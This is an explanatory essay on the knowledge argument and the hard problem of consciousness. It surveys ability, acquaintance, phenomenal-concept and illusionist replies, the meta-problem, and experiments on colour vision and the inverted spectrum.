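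Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that know-how is itself knowledge of a fact. On their account, knowing how to imagine red is knowing, in a practical way, that a certain method is a way to imagine it. This may be compatible with Lewis's position, although it seems to undermine it. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz thinks that nearly everyone who writes about the ability view wrongly takes it to exclude factual knowledge. Lewis needs the claim that Mary rules out no possibilities when she first sees red. Perhaps she already knew that the method was a way for people to imagine red, and now knows it in a practical way too. But this is very close to the reply that she learns an old fact under a new concept.

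### Does she only become acquainted with red?

Someone can know all about Paris from books and still not know Paris. Conee thinks Mary's position is similar. On his view, acquaintance is a third kind of knowledge, distinct from knowing facts and having abilities. Knowing something by acquaintance means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for a felt quality means experiencing it. If the quality of red experiences is a physical property, Mary can know every fact about it in her room, including when other people's experiences have it, but she can't be acquainted with it until she sees something red.

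This view easily accounts for red17, since Mary is acquainted with the shade while she looks at it, whether or not she remembers it later. A case from Martine Nida-Rümelin is harder to explain. Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for one with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, but nothing from which she could learn which colour is which. She looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and wonders which of them shows the colour that other people see when they look at a clear sky. She might guess the red one. She finds out only when she goes outside.

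Marianna was already acquainted with blue when she made her guess, so she must learn something else outside. This seems to be a fact about other people, since her guess could have been wrong. Conee could say that she already knew the fact in physical terms but had not connected it with the blue slide. But then she gains more than acquaintance, and he too needs something like the reply about old facts and new concepts. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye combine the two ideas, arguing that Mary knows what red is like only if her knowledge of a proposition is suitably related to her acquaintance with red.

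Gertler also asks why having an experience should be the most direct way to know about it. Having a physical property is not usually a good way to find out about it; people can have high blood pressure for years without knowing, for example. A dualist can say that felt qualities are special because they reveal themselves to whoever has them, but Gertler thinks a physicalist has no explanation.

Paul Churchland had also suggested that Mary gains knowledge by acquaintance, and he argued that Jackson's reasoning would work just as well against dualism. Suppose a dualist gives Mary televised lectures on qualia and the laws that govern them. She would still seem to learn something on leaving the room, so by the same reasoning dualism must be incomplete too. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could plausibly tell Mary everything in physics, but that there is no reason to think they could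 tell her everything about qualia.

### Could a fact be physical if only experience can teach it?

Jackson assumes that Mary can learn every physical fact from black-and-white lectures. Owen Flanagan questions this by separating two claims: that everything is physical, and that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. He thinks Mary's case may refute the second claim but not the first. Alex Moran made a similar proposal in 2023. He calls a fact narrowly physical if fundamental physics reveals it, and broadly physical if it holds entirely because of narrowly physical facts. What it is like to see red could be broadly physical, even if Mary can learn it only by leaving the room.

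These proposals make it harder to say what "physical" means. Defining it by today's physics won't work, because today's physics is incomplete and probably partly wrong. Defining it by a completed physics makes it hard to judge what lectures could teach, because nobody knows what that physics would contain. This is Hempel's dilemma. One answer is that any future physics will still describe structure and dynamics, which people can write as mathematics in black and white. If so, Mary can learn all the narrowly physical facts, and any fact that only experience can teach is not narrowly physical.

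Such a fact could still be broadly physical if the narrowly physical facts guarantee it. But some non-physicalists could also accept this guarantee. Emergentists hold that new kinds of property arise from physical ones, and they could say that this happens necessarily. Moran's definition requires more than a guarantee, since the fact must hold entirely *because of* narrowly physical facts, but philosophers dispute whether even this makes a fact physical.

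A clearer approach, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Chalmers, is to use "physical" only in the narrow sense and ask whether the narrowly physical facts guarantee everything else. If they don't guarantee what Mary learns, physicalism is false. The story about Mary can't settle this without the premise that a perfect reasoner could deduce from the physical facts anything they guarantee.

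### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson kept that premise when he became a physicalist. He thinks someone with a full enough physical description could deduce the facts about water, and that if physicalism is true, the same must hold for experience. Mary could then in principle deduce what seeing red is like, and her apparent inability to do so must be an illusion.

Jackson changed his mind because of a problem about causes. In 1982 he held that qualia have no effect on the physical world. He argues in *Postscript on Qualia* that people would then have no good reason to believe in them. People know what red looks like because seeing red leaves a trace in memory, so Mary's change from not knowing to knowing must have a complete physical explanation. Since people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires, what Mary learns can't go beyond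 the physical facts.

Jackson had earlier tried to answer this sort of worry with an example about newspapers. A report in *The Times* that the football club Spurs won is good evidence that *The Telegraph* reported it too, although neither report caused the other. In the same way, people's behaviour could be evidence of their qualia if the brain causes both. He now replies that people know the two reports have a common cause only because newspapers have affected them in the past. Qualia that never affect anything physical couldn't have given people such evidence.

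This is a good argument against qualia with no physical effects. It is less effective against dualists who think experiences help move the body, because they deny that Mary's change has a complete physical explanation. Jackson assumes their view is false. The argument also doesn't show where the reasoning about Mary goes wrong.

In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson traces the mistake to how people think about redness. He adopts representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents things as being. When people attend to an experience of red, they seem to find only the redness of the tomato. Jackson concludes that redness is a property the experience represents the tomato as having, not a property of the experience itself. A belief in fairies represents the world as containing magical beings, but nothing magical has to exist, even in the believer's head.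 Similarly, an experience could represent a tomato as having a striking non-physical quality that nothing actually has. Mary could in principle deduce what other people's experiences represent, so she isn't missing a property of them.

Jackson also explains why redness seems non-physical. Finding out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year takes a lot of information, but people can see at a glance that something is round. He thinks that colour vision detects complicated relations between things just as quickly, so colour seems to be a simple property of the object itself, like roundness. But no simple physical property fits, so people conclude that colour is non-physical.

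Representationalists also have to explain why seeing a red tomato feels different from merely believing that one is there, since both represent the same thing. Jackson lists five features of sensory experience:

- It represents many things at once, such as colour, shape, place and movement.
- It represents them inseparably. A sentence can mention a tomato's shape without its colour, but a visual experience can't show one without the other.
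- It is immediate, unlike learning about the tomato by reading a note.
- It represents the object as affecting the person who perceives it.
- It changes what people believe without itself being a belief.

Jackson argues that a state with all these features must have a feel. Mary enters such a state for the first time when she leaves her room, and on his view, knowing what it is like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. Jackson thus agrees with Lewis and Nemirow, though he thinks he needed representationalism to know they were right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he didn't have to accept their view, because he could have said that Mary only seems to learn something. By accepting it, he also takes on the problem of shades that people can see but not remember.

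Torin Alter doubts that representationalism removes the original difficulty. In her room, Mary can know that other people's brain states represent tomatoes as red and that these states have all five of Jackson's features, but she still seems not to know what it is like to represent something as red in this way. Jackson would say that this impression comes from the same mistake about redness. But the five features concern only what a state represents and what it does, so appealing to them is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks a feeling is more than a function.

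## Could the gap lie in how we think about experience?

Most physicalists accept that Mary learns something when she leaves her black-and-white room, but they think she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Illusionists, a smaller group, deny that experiences have the special qualities she seems to discover. On both views, the physical facts leave nothing out, and the apparent gap comes from how people think about their own experiences.

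### Old facts and new concepts

Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. Someone may know that Hesperus is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus is one. When she finds out, she learns something, but there is no extra planet and no extra fact about Venus.

Many physicalists think Mary is in a similar position. In her room she has a scientific concept of the brain state people are in when they see red, and she knows everything about the state under that concept. When she sees the tomato, they say, she gains a phenomenal concept of that same state, which is a concept people normally gain by having the experience. She can now think "seeing red is like *this*". The thought is new to her, but she already knew the fact that makes it true.

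This would also explain why zombies are conceivable. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet describe phenomenal concepts as isolated, meaning that we can't reason our way to them from physical concepts. However much physical information someone has, she can still think that all of it might be true while *this* feeling is missing. Zombies could then be conceivable but impossible, as 36% of respondents believed in a survey of philosophers published in 2014.

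The comparison with Venus has a weakness, though. People identify Hesperus by its appearance in the evening and Phosphorus by its appearance in the morning, which are two different properties of Venus. If Mary's concepts work the same way, she identifies the brain state by its physical properties under one concept and by how it feels under the other. How it feels would then be a second property, and physicalists would have to show that it too is physical. They therefore need phenomenal concepts to refer to brain states directly, not by way of another property.

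### Recognising an experience, or quoting it

Brian Loar argues that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A walker in the desert may learn to recognise a kind of cactus and think of it as "one of those", without knowing any botany. She recognises the cactus by how it looks, but Loar thinks an experience of red triggers her concept of it directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levine objects that triggering doesn't explain how an experience is present to the mind of someone thinking about it. Smoke, for example, triggers an alarm without making the alarm aware of smoke.

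David Papineau and Katalin Balog tried to explain this closeness by comparing phenomenal concepts to quotation. A sentence can mention a word by containing it between quotation marks. In the same way, a thought about an experience might contain the experience, or an imagined copy of it, in the form "that state: ...". This explains why Mary couldn't have the thought in her room, since she had no experience of red to put into it. But it is less clear why a thought should be about something because it contains it. Writing isn't about iron just because the ink has iron filings in it. Papineau had given up the quotational account by 2007, while Balog went on to develop it.

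Derek Ball argued in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts, if these are concepts that only experience can provide. People often have concepts of things they know little about because they rely on other speakers. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether the tree outside is an elm. Mary can rely on people who have seen red, so she may already have the concept they use for the experience. Ball thinks this undermines the knowledge argument and the physicalist reply, because both depend on Mary lacking a concept.

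Torin Alter replies that Mary has the concept in her room but doesn't master it until she sees red. This seems a reasonable repair, since someone who could already think about elms clearly makes progress when she learns to tell them from beeches. Physicalists can say that Mary comes to master a new way of thinking about an old fact, while their opponents can say that mastery reveals a new fact.

### Chalmers's master argument

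Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can meet both of the requirements physicalists need it to meet. Any such account identifies a special feature of the concepts, for example that they contain the experiences they are about. This feature has to explain what people know about their experiences, and why people's concepts have it must itself be physically explainable. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a zombie whose concepts lack the feature.

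- If we can, the physical facts don't explain the feature, for the same reason that they don't explain experience. The gap has only moved.
- If we can't, then the zombies we conceive of have the feature too. But zombies don't know what we know about experience, so the feature can't explain our knowledge.

Chalmers allows physicalists to describe phenomenal concepts neutrally, by the part they play in perception and introspection, so that zombies could have them. He doesn't rely on the claim that zombies lack these concepts by definition, which might seem true because zombies have no experiences for the concepts to refer to.

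The second half of the argument depends on zombies knowing less than people do. Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary, who leaves her room and sees a tomato. She gains the ability to sort red things from others, and she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see the tomato, so, unlike Mary, she doesn't learn what it is like.

The quotational account illustrates the dilemma. Suppose engineers build a machine that can insert one of its internal states into a thought of the form "that state: ...". If they swap in another state with the same causes and effects, they have no reason to expect the machine to know the difference. It can refer to its state, but it doesn't know what the state is like. If the account starts with a felt experience instead, it is easier to see how the thinker could know what the experience is like, but then the account has assumed experience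 without explaining it physically.

One reply is that zombies do share our position. Balog suggests that a zombie's word "experience" refers to one of its brain states, so when a zombie says it has experiences, it is right. Chalmers tests this by imagining two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. The one who says no seems to be right, but Balog's view implies that the one who says yes is. This is some evidence against her view, though not very strong, because it depends on intuitions about what words would mean in a situation that physicalists think is impossible.

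Murillo-Lara objects that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies don't share our position. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that people have, so their ignorance need not come from a fault in the account of concepts. A camera takes no picture in complete darkness, but its lens still helps to explain the pictures it takes in daylight. Similarly, phenomenal concepts might explain what people know, given that they have experiences.

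Chalmers would say that this leaves the experiences unexplained. That is true, but physicalists who take the identity of experiences with brain states as basic already accept it. Chalmers thinks their most reasonable response is to accept a gap between physical processes and phenomenal concepts as well. Phenomenal concepts then give nobody a reason to become a physicalist, but they can help someone who already has a reason, such as the argument about what causes people's actions, to understand why physicalism seems false.

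### Are felt qualities an illusion?

Keith Frankish (2016) argues in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that this compromise is unstable. He says that if phenomenal concepts referred only to "something or other" inside us, nobody would find it strange for that something to be physical, but if they refer to feelings, physicalists still have to explain how a feeling can be physical. He instead denies that experiences have felt qualities and tries to explain why they seem to have them.

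Frankish compares the ways of responding to felt qualities with how scientists might respond to someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. They could accept the power and revise physics, accept it and look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, or suspect a trick and try to find out how it works. He recommends the last approach for felt qualities.

Many physicalists accept a weaker form of illusionism. They think the way red looks is a real, physical quality of the viewer's experience, and that she is wrong only in thinking it private or indescribable. Frankish's stronger view is that there is no such quality. When she looks at the red circle, her brain enters a complicated state that represents a colour and affects her memory, mood and readiness to act. Introspection gives her a very simplified picture of this state, so she takes it to have a single, indescribable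 quality.

Daniel Dennett compares conscious experience to the folder icons on a computer screen, which give users a simplified picture of the machine. Users can move files by dragging folders around, but there are no folders inside the machine. The comparison is imperfect because, in Dennett's view, the brain has no inner screen and no inner user looking at it. He thinks many separate unconscious processes produce the brain's simplified picture and react to it.

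Illusionists accept that people see colours, feel pain and have an inner life, provided these words don't imply felt qualities. Frankish thinks ordinary talk about how experiences feel is much like a theatregoer's remark that King Lear's anguish was heartbreaking, which makes sense even though nobody on stage was in anguish. He thinks most people, unlike the theatregoer, don't realise they are describing a fiction.

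His main argument is that felt qualities have the marks of an illusion, because they resist physical explanation and people can detect them only from one point of view. He thinks that if there is even a small chance that people are mistaken about these qualities, a mistake is the best explanation. But dualists, who think the qualities are real and non-physical, would expect the same marks. The argument therefore depends on a general preference for explanations that don't add to physics, and on whether people could be mistaken.

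### Is an illusion itself an experience?

The philosopher John Searle argues that nobody can be mistaken about having a conscious experience. A straight stick can look bent in water, but if it seems to someone that she is having a conscious experience, she is having one. In his words, with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish answers that "seems" is ambiguous. It could mean that the viewer has an inner experience with a reddish feel, in which case there would obviously be a reddish feel. But illusionists mean only that her brain represents her as having such an experience. A representation need not have the quality it represents, just as a fuel gauge need not contain petrol. It can also be wrong, as when a broken gauge reads "full" but the tank is empty.

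This answer defeats the charge that illusionism contradicts itself. It doesn't make illusionism plausible, because a fuel gauge has no impression that it is full of petrol, while the viewer does have the impression that she is seeing something red. Illusionists have to explain how a representation could produce such a vivid impression without any felt quality of its own. Frankish accepts this and calls it the illusion problem.

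Chalmers objects that experience is one of the facts a theory has to explain, so a theory that denies it has failed. He thinks people are directly acquainted with their experiences, in a way that leaves no room for error. Frankish replies that this certainty would be useless, because a person has to represent an experience to think or talk about it, and any representation can be wrong. This is a good objection to treating everything people *say* about experience as certain, but it is less effective against someone who thinks her evidence is the experience itself, whatever she says about it.

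Illusionism is also much harder to believe than similar claims about other things. Many people readily accept that tomatoes don't have the simple red quality they appear to have, but few can accept that their experiences lack felt qualities. Derk Pereboom suggests that this is because people can check their perception of colour with instruments or from other positions, but can't check introspection. This may explain why people fail to notice an error, but hardly why they find it unthinkable that they could be wrong. People can't check most of their memories either, yet they easily accept that a particular memory may be false.

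### Explaining why people find consciousness puzzling

Whether or not illusionism is true, people say that experience is hard to explain. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) uses the term "meta-problem" for the problem of explaining why they say this. It is one of the easy problems because it concerns what people say and judge. Chalmers wants a solution that doesn't mention experience, so that illusionists and their opponents can both accept it.

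The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory offers one possible solution. In attention, huge numbers of interactions between cells strengthen some of the brain's signals at the expense of others. Graziano proposes that the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention. When the viewer looks at the red circle, this model leaves out the cells and signals and represents only a simple relation between her and the circle, which she calls awareness. She can introspect only through this model, so she reports that she is aware of the circle and finds no mechanism that could explain her awareness. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, a machine built this way could claim to be conscious and be unable to discover by introspection that its claims came from computations.

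Chalmers thinks a simplified self-model is probably part of the answer, but he doubts that it represents attention, because people also seem to be aware of things they aren't attending to. A bigger difficulty is that people have simplified models of their other mental states too. Someone who believes that Paris is in France doesn't know which brain cells are responsible, but she doesn't feel that the belief must be more than a brain process. A solution has to explain why seeing red seems so different. Chalmers suggests that people feel directly acquainted with colours and experiences but not with beliefs, though he admits that this is closer to a description of what needs explaining than an explanation.

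Papineau, who helped develop the idea of phenomenal concepts, agrees that more is needed. In his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, he says that the conceptual gap between physical and phenomenal facts never plausibly explained why people find consciousness puzzling.

In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) look for the answer in human social life. They start from a theory by Andy Clark and colleagues that the brain is very certain of conclusions such as "that is red" but much less certain of what explains them, which makes redness seem like a mysterious thing in its own right. Fernando and colleagues think this omits why people began to talk about redness at all. Humans want others to understand them, so they invent words, gestures and pictures for their inner states. Other apes can tell when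 they are uncertain, but they don't invent signals to share what an experience is like.

Language can't carry everything people perceive. Fernando and colleagues estimate that one eye sends about 10 million bits a second, based on a million nerve fibres each firing ten times a second. Reading four words a second, at six characters a word and eight bits a character, comes to about 190 bits a second. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 50,000. People want to be understood perfectly, so no description of an experience ever satisfies them, and they conclude that something about it must be beyond explanation.

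This may well explain why people find experiences hard to put into words, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the hard problem, because some very simple experiences are just as puzzling. Three numbers are enough to reproduce a screen filled with a single shade of red exactly, but Mary couldn't learn from them what it looks like. Fernando and colleagues could answer that even plain red involves a rich pattern of eye movements and reactions. They would then have to show that people find experiences more puzzling when there is more for a description to leave out. They are also not illusionists, and disagree with Dennett's view that judging something to be pink is all there is to seeming to see pink.

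It is also uncertain how many people share the puzzlement. Chalmers cites a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, in which people thought science would have more trouble explaining things tied to subjective experience than other things. Irvine argues that some people may not find consciousness puzzling, and that current solutions fit badly with this possibility. If everyone has a simplified self-model, culture or education would also have to help explain why only some people see a problem.

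### Does explaining the belief undermine it?

Suppose scientists solve the meta-problem by explaining, without mentioning experience, why people are convinced that their experiences have felt qualities. According to the debunking argument, people would then have no good reason for that conviction. If every report of a flying saucer came from someone who had seen a weather balloon, the reports would be no evidence of flying saucers. Frankish points out that even many dualists think physical causes can explain everything people say about consciousness.

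A small computer program built by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris gives the argument some support. It uses logical deduction to produce statements that resemble, in some respects, what people say about their experiences, yet most people would deny that anything so simple is conscious. The program shows that a system without experience could make such statements. It does not show that people make them for the same reasons, because its designers chose the principles it reasons from.

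The argument is vulnerable because an explanation can leave out one of the causes of what it explains. A programmer can explain a chess computer's move entirely in terms of its program, but the computer still needs its chips to make the move. Chalmers notes that experience could be like the chips. If experiences are brain states, as many physicalists think, they help to cause what people say about them, even if an explanation of those reports describes only computations. Dualists who think experience moves the body can say something similar. Like Jackson's later argument about causes, the debunking argument is therefore most effective against the view that qualia have no physical effects. The weather balloon comparison fits the other views poorly, because flying saucers play no part in causing the reports of them.

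An illusionist could answer that the same computations would produce the same conviction in a zombie, so the conviction would arise whether or not felt qualities exist. But a person dreaming of a table may be as convinced that it is there as someone sitting at a real one, and that doesn't show that the person at the real table lacks good reason to believe in it. To debunk the conviction, illusionists would have to show that felt qualities play no part in producing it in people, which solving the meta-problem wouldn't do by itself.

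Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, thinks that physicalists who call experience an illusion threaten the evidence for their own picture of the world, because people learned physics by observing it. Illusionists can reply that observation only has to be reliable, and that people can check it with instruments and against each other's reports. This reply seems enough to protect physics, although it assumes that a reliable process can provide evidence even if nothing about it is felt.

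White (2021), in *Thoughts on Chalmers' "Meta-problem"*, doubts that the meta-problem can help with the hard problem at all. Illusionists, dualists and other physicalists can each explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and White argues that nobody can tell which explanation is right without first taking a side. This is probably too pessimistic about the mechanism, since experiments could show whether people's judgements about consciousness depend on a model of attention. But even if those judgements do, illusionists could say that the model creates a false belief, and their opponents could say that it is how people learn about something real.

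The meta-problem may be more useful for testing theories that accept experience as real. Chalmers argues that the process a theory identifies as the basis of consciousness should help explain what people say about consciousness. Integrated information theory has trouble with this. According to the theory, a computer with no integrated information, and so no experience, could run the same computations as a brain and make all the same reports. Global workspace theory does somewhat better, because people can plausibly report only information that the brain has broadcast widely. But its supporters still have to explain why broadcasting information would leave people puzzled about how it feels.

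## Can experiments on colour vision narrow the gap?

Nobody has been in Mary's position, but some people have been in situations that partly resemble it. A few lived without colour until a treatment changed what they saw, and a few others have seen a colour that no ordinary light produces. Other experiments compare how colours relate to one another for different people, which bears on whether two people who both say "red" have the same experience.

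### Seeing colour late

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, had complete achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition in which the cones don't work. He saw only with his rods, the retinal cells most people rely on in dim light. In 1990 he wrote that his knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours are. His report fits the story about Mary, but it is weak evidence for the knowledge argument. Dennett had complained that people who find the story convincing imagine someone who knows a great deal rather than everything, and Nordby only knew a great deal. He also never gained colour vision, so he couldn't find out whether seeing red would surprise him.

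Gene therapy has since given some people with achromatopsia a limited response to colour. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four people who had received working copies of a gene that cones need. Each had the treatment in one eye, so the other provided a comparison. According to DeMarco, in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, three were adults and one was a seven-year-old.

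Standard clinical tests detected no colour vision in the treated eyes. But one patient sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said it looked as if it was glowing, and asked what colour it was. Another said red things seemed to be on a different level from the screen. McKyton's team designed three new tests to find out what had changed.

The first test was of lightness. Rods respond poorly to long wavelengths, so red things look dark to someone who sees only with rods. If the treatment had simply made red things look brighter, they should have looked lighter through the treated eye. Red things did look lighter to the child, but not to the adults.

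In the second test, the four participants looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of various brightnesses, so they couldn't identify it by brightness alone. All four could find a red stripe with the treated eye but not with the other. Two could detect only red, one could also detect yellow, and one adult could detect red, yellow and cyan.

They were slow, though. When they searched for a red circle among grey ones, they took longer the more grey circles there were. People with ordinary vision spot a single red item almost at once, however many grey ones surround it.

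So the patients apparently saw something about red things besides their lightness, though very little. Justin Jackson's *Gene therapy to restore color vision in complete achromatopsia patients* (2023) reports that they were tested one to three years after treatment, with little sign that the brain had learned to make more use of the new signals. Signals from the rods may mask those from the cones in daylight. The visual cortex may also have developed differently without cone signals, in which case treating children should work better. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* gives this some support, as it found strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex of two out of four treated children aged 10 to 15.

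The patient with the bedspread was in much the same position as Marianna, who sees coloured slides before she knows which one matches the sky. The patient was already having the new experience when she asked which colour it was. She learned from McKyton's answer that red things cause this experience in her, but not what red looks like to McKyton, since most people don't see red as a glow. Her case supports the view that being acquainted with an experience is different from knowing which colour it goes with. But she had not known all the physical facts beforehand, and her visual system probably could not produce the ordinary experience of red.

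### A colour outside the natural range

People with ordinary colour vision can also see a new colour. The cones' sensitivities overlap so much that no ordinary light stimulates the M cones alone. In the invented numbers for the Rayleigh match, the M cones supplied only 53% of the response to the green beam. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to bring this share closer to 100% by aiming a laser at individual M cones.

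The researchers first identified the type of each cone in a patch of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's retina. The person then stared at a fixed point while the system tracked the retina's movements and fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of light a second at chosen cones. The pulses filled a square in the person's view, slightly to one side of the point and about twice as wide as the full moon appears in the sky.

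Five people made 222 colour matches using this system. They described the colour from the M cones as teal or blue-green, and the team named it "olo". All of them gave it 4 out of 4 for saturation, which is how strong a colour looks compared with grey or white. The closest single-wavelength lights averaged 2.9.

The matches are better evidence than the ratings. Single-wavelength lights are the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce, but every participant had to add white to olo before it matched one. When the team aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, participants saw the laser's ordinary colour instead, so the effect depended on which cones the light reached. The team estimates that about two-thirds of the light that cones absorbed still went to neighbouring cones, so nobody has yet seen the colour that M cones would produce entirely on their own.

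Fong and colleagues could calculate from the properties of cones that olo would lie outside the natural range, but this doesn't show that anyone could deduce what it looks like from physics alone. People who know ordinary teal can try to imagine a stronger one, much as Conee's Martha can imagine cherry red because she has seen two similar reds, but Mary has no colours to start from. From the calculation she can learn how olo relates to other colours, which is the kind of fact Chalmers already accepts that physics can supply.

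A closer test would need someone with complete physical knowledge and a brain able to see colour, but no experience of colour. Even this would probably not settle the knowledge argument, because the two sides disagree about how to describe what she gains, and her reaction would not show which description is right. If she were surprised by red, physicalists could still say that she had gained only abilities, acquaintance or a new way of thinking about an old fact. If she weren't surprised, Jackson's early supporters could ask whether she had deduced what red looks like or, like RoboMary, had put herself into the relevant state.

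### Could your red be my green?

Suppose tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and the other way round. Both people learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", so their words don't reveal the difference. Philosophers call this case the inverted spectrum, and Allen notes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that John Locke described a version of it.

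If two people could differ like this while all their inner states played the same roles in perception, thought and action, experience would be more than a function. The case would refute physicalism only if the two people were also physically identical. Supporters of this argument say that such a pair is possible because it is conceivable, and they argue the same way about zombies. If the two people's brains differ, physicalists can easily explain why their experiences differ.

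A well-known reply, developed by the philosopher C. L. Hardin in the 1980s, is that a swap would show because colours are not arranged symmetrically. For example, the strongest yellows are light and the strongest blues are dark. Someone who saw a lemon with its usual lightness but with yellow and blue swapped would have to see a very light and very strong blue, which does not occur in ordinary experience. Yellow also looks brown or olive when it darkens, while blue still looks blue. Someone whose yellow and blue were completely swapped should therefore disagree with other people about which colours are light and which change character when they darken.

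This is a good reply to simple swaps. It doesn't rule out creatures with a symmetrical set of colours, or a person whose colour experiences are all unlike anyone else's but have the same pattern of similarities. Still, experiments can answer part of the question by testing whether the pattern of similarities is uneven enough to identify each colour.

### Matching colours without their names

Ana and Ben each look at four coloured cards and rate how different every pair looks, where 0 means identical. The table gives two invented sets of ratings. In each case, Ben gives the same ratings as Ana.

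| Pair of cards | Symmetrical ratings | Uneven ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 7 | 8 |
| Yellow and blue | 7 | 9 |
| Red and yellow | 5 | 6 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 5 |
| Green and yellow | 5 | 4 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 7 |

An analyst who doesn't know which of Ben's cards is which tries to match them to Ana's using only the ratings. For each of the 24 possible matchings, she compares Ana's six ratings with Ben's ratings for the corresponding pairs, squares the differences and adds them up. A total of 0 is a perfect match.

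With the symmetrical ratings, eight of the 24 matches score 0. One of them is correct, but another swaps red and green, and the analyst cannot tell from the ratings which to prefer. With the uneven ratings, only the correct match scores 0. Swapping red and green pairs 6 with 4 twice and 5 with 7 twice, so that match scores 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16.

Suppose that Ben's red and green experiences are swapped relative to Ana's, but his experiences resemble one another in the same way hers do. With the uneven pattern, he would rate red and yellow as 4 apart, and green and yellow as 6. The best match would pair his red card with Ana's green one, and the analyst would detect the swap when she turned the cards over. If the ratings were symmetrical, she could not detect it.

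Researchers use a more flexible version of this method, which *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* sets out. It finds the match Γ that minimises the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

[D(i,j) − D′(k,l)]² × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l).

Here D(i,j) is the difference between colours i and j in the first set of ratings, and D′(k,l) is the difference between colours k and l in the second. Γ(i,k) is the weight given to matching colour i with colour k, so one colour can match several others to different degrees. The smallest total is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two patterns.

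In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 93 colours. They collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble telling red from green. The colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the team pooled the ratings of people in groups of 128. For each group, they represented each colour as a point in a 20-dimensional space, placing the points so that the distances between them fitted the group's ratings as well as possible.

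There are too many ways of matching 93 colours to check them all (the number has 145 digits), so the team ran 200 searches for each comparison, with different settings and starting points, and kept the match with the lowest total. They chose this match before checking whether it paired each colour with itself. They repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was in the best three | Correct colour was in the best five |
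|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The successful matches suggest that the common pattern is not so symmetrical that reds and greens, say, could trade places unnoticed. Typical and colour-blind groups probably matched poorly because reds and greens lie much closer together in the colour-blind groups' pattern. In one pair of groups, the labelled ratings still had a correlation of 0.66, so the scores of 3.8% and 51% don't show that the two kinds of viewer have almost nothing in common. Kawakita and colleagues also ran simulations in which patterns with a correlation of about 0.7 produced anything from a nearly perfect match to one no better than chance. A small local difference can make the search settle on a completely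 different match.

The results reveal little about any particular pair of people. If two or three members of a group of 128 had swapped colours, the group's pattern would hardly change. The team estimates that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements for a reliable individual comparison. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 preprint by Togashi and colleagues on aligning the colour patterns of individuals, the comparison needed to address the inverted-spectrum question.

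Even a perfect match between two individuals would not prove that they have the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient. They also accept that ratings may partly reflect concepts and knowledge about colours rather than how the colours look.

### Reading one brain with data from others

In a 2025 study, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels compared people's brain activity instead of their ratings. They recorded activity across the visual areas of 15 people with typical colour vision who were looking at red, green and yellow. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, the researchers could predict which colour a person was seeing from that person's brain activity alone. The spatial pattern of colour responses differed between brain areas but was consistent between people. Bannert and Bartels suspect that some functional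 or evolutionary pressure keeps the pattern similar between people, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*.

The study tested only three colours at two levels of brightness. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* also notes that the scanner measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so it could miss differences between individual cells. Bannert himself says the results don't show that one person's red looks the same as another's.

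For someone who already accepts that experience depends on the brain, the finding of similar responses makes it somewhat less likely that typical viewers have very different experiences of red. But the inverted-spectrum argument against physicalism concerns people whose brains are *exactly* alike, and the scanner would give the same results for them whether or not their experiences were swapped.

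### Are colours nothing more than their relations?

Some researchers hold the stronger view that what it is like to see red consists entirely in how that experience relates to others. We can call this structuralism about qualia. If it is true, two people whose colour experiences have all the same relations have the same colour experiences, and the inverted spectrum is impossible unless the relations are symmetrical.

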